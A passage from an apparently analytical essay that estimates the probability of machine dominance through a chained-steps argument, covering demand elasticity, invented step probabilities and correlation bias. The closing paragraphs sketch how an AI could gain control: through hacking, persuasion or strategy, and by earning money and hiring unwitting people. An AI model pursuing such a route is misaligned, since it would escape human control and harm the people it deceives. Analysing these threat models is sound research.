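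The economist John Quiggin has made a related point since 2005, when he reviewed Kurzweil's book. *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026) reprints the review, which begins with his complaint that the book took six weeks to reach him from America, as long as it would have taken to reach his great-grandfather, while he could download shelves of other books in minutes. He argued that progress had been extraordinary in computing but slow in much else, including transport.

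Quiggin now adds the question of demand. Economists measure how strongly demand responds to price by its elasticity, ε. If ε is constant and the price of computation falls to a fraction p of its old level,

quantity bought is multiplied by p^(−ε), and total spending by p^(1−ε).

Suppose the price of computation falls to a hundredth of its current level. If the price elasticity of demand, ε, is 0.8, people buy about 40 times as much computation but spend only 40 percent as much on it. If ε is 1, spending stays the same. If ε is 1.2, they buy about 250 times as much and spend 2.5 times as much. Quiggin thinks ε has been close to 1 for decades, which has kept computing's share of the economy roughly constant. If superintelligent agents arrive, he expects AI to grow until it takes over the economy. Otherwise, he expects programming and mathematics to change radically, many other fields to change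 hardly at all, and most of the money invested in data centres to be lost. He finds the second outcome slightly more plausible but says no one can tell which will happen.

This matters for the first step of the chain, because most of the growth in training compute now comes from larger budgets, and disappointing revenue would end that growth. It is less informative about the last step, because machines could account for little spending and still make many of the important decisions, just as courts have great power but receive a tiny share of national income.

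Williams, a philosopher sympathetic to the sceptics, thinks their best arguments mostly concern speed and scale. He divides the case for superintelligence into three predictions: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce machines far better than people at virtually every cognitive task, and those machines will transform the world soon after. He thinks critics can show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and social change more gradual than predicted. He adds that none of their arguments is decisive, so they have to allow that the predictions might be right, and that possibility should weigh heavily in public decisions.

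Williams describes Kapoor and colleagues well, since they accept that AI will keep improving and will transform society. His description fits the question of machine dominance less well, because someone can agree that machines will become more able without believing that they will end up in charge. How fast AI improves can also change the outcome, because a society with thirty years to prepare can build safeguards that a society with two years cannot.

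### Multiplying the steps

The argument from computing power to machine dominance has five steps. The table below gives the chance that each step holds by 2045 if all the earlier ones do. The numbers are invented and only show how the steps combine. The first case assumes that gains in one ability carry over broadly to others, and the second assumes that machines remain strong in some abilities and weak in others. The last two columns show a range that critics and defenders might choose from, and how much that range could change the result.

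| Step | Broad transfer | Uneven profile | Range | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computing power keeps growing | 90% | 90% | 80–98% | 1.2 |
| 2. It reaches a sufficient level | 90% | 90% | 70–98% | 1.4 |
| 3. That level yields ability | 80% | 80% | 60–95% | 1.6 |
| 4. The ability covers virtually all domains | 80% | 15% | 15–80% | 5.3 |
| 5. Superiority becomes dominance | 30% | 30% | 5–60% | 12 |
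| All five | 16% | 3% | | |

Only step 4 differs between the two cases, and it changes the result more than fivefold. Across the full ranges, step 5 affects the result even more, because people who accept every earlier step still disagree completely about control. The hardware steps, on which Moravec and Kurzweil worked hardest, affect it least. Being certain of the first three steps would raise the result for broad transfer only from 16 to 24 percent. Language models have narrowed the range for step 3. It would have been much wider in 2011, because Allen and Greaves doubted then that anyone would develop the software by 2045.

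Estimates made by multiplying the probabilities of successive steps are often too low. The multiplication is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and people tend to judge each step separately. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world. In one, every step has a 90 percent chance, and in the other, 30 percent. Someone who doesn't know which world they are in would give each step 60 percent on its own, and multiplying five of these gives about 8 percent. The true chance is the average of 0.9⁵ and 0.3⁵, or about 30 percent. Each success is evidence of being in the easier world, so once the first four steps have happened, the fifth has about an 89 percent chance.

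In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him an even chance at each and arrived at about 2 percent. Trump's eventual win does not by itself refute that forecast, but a candidate who survives the first stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start.

A chain also covers only one route to machine dominance. If dominance had a 10 percent chance of arising by some other route whenever this chain failed, its total probability would be 24 percent with broad transfer and 13 percent with an uneven profile. Dominance would then be about half as likely with an uneven profile as with broad transfer, instead of a fifth as likely.

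### Whether a few abilities would be enough

The most obvious other route leaves out step 4. People dominate squirrels and chimpanzees, even though squirrels are better at remembering where thousands of acorns are buried and chimpanzees are better at climbing. If a few abilities are decisive, machines could end up in control even if Kelly is right that no machine will do everything better than people. Bostrom's list suggests that these abilities might be AI research, hacking, persuasion, strategy and the invention of weapons.

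Machines will probably not acquire the skills needed for dominance all at once. A computer can check whether a hacking attempt has worked, so developers can train that skill intensively. AI research is only partly checkable, because developers can measure whether a new training method lowers the error, but it is harder to evaluate the choice of which questions to pursue. A strategy for gaining power over a country may take years to succeed or fail, and developers cannot run a million trials of it in a data centre. Machines may learn a good deal about strategy from books and simulations, but these are less effective than practice.

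A single weakness can also outweigh many strengths. Today's machines depend on people to build their chips and maintain their power supply, and robots still fail at most hard physical tasks. A system that took control by force before robots improved would put its own survival at risk. But it might not need robots if it could earn money and hire people, who might not know who employed them.
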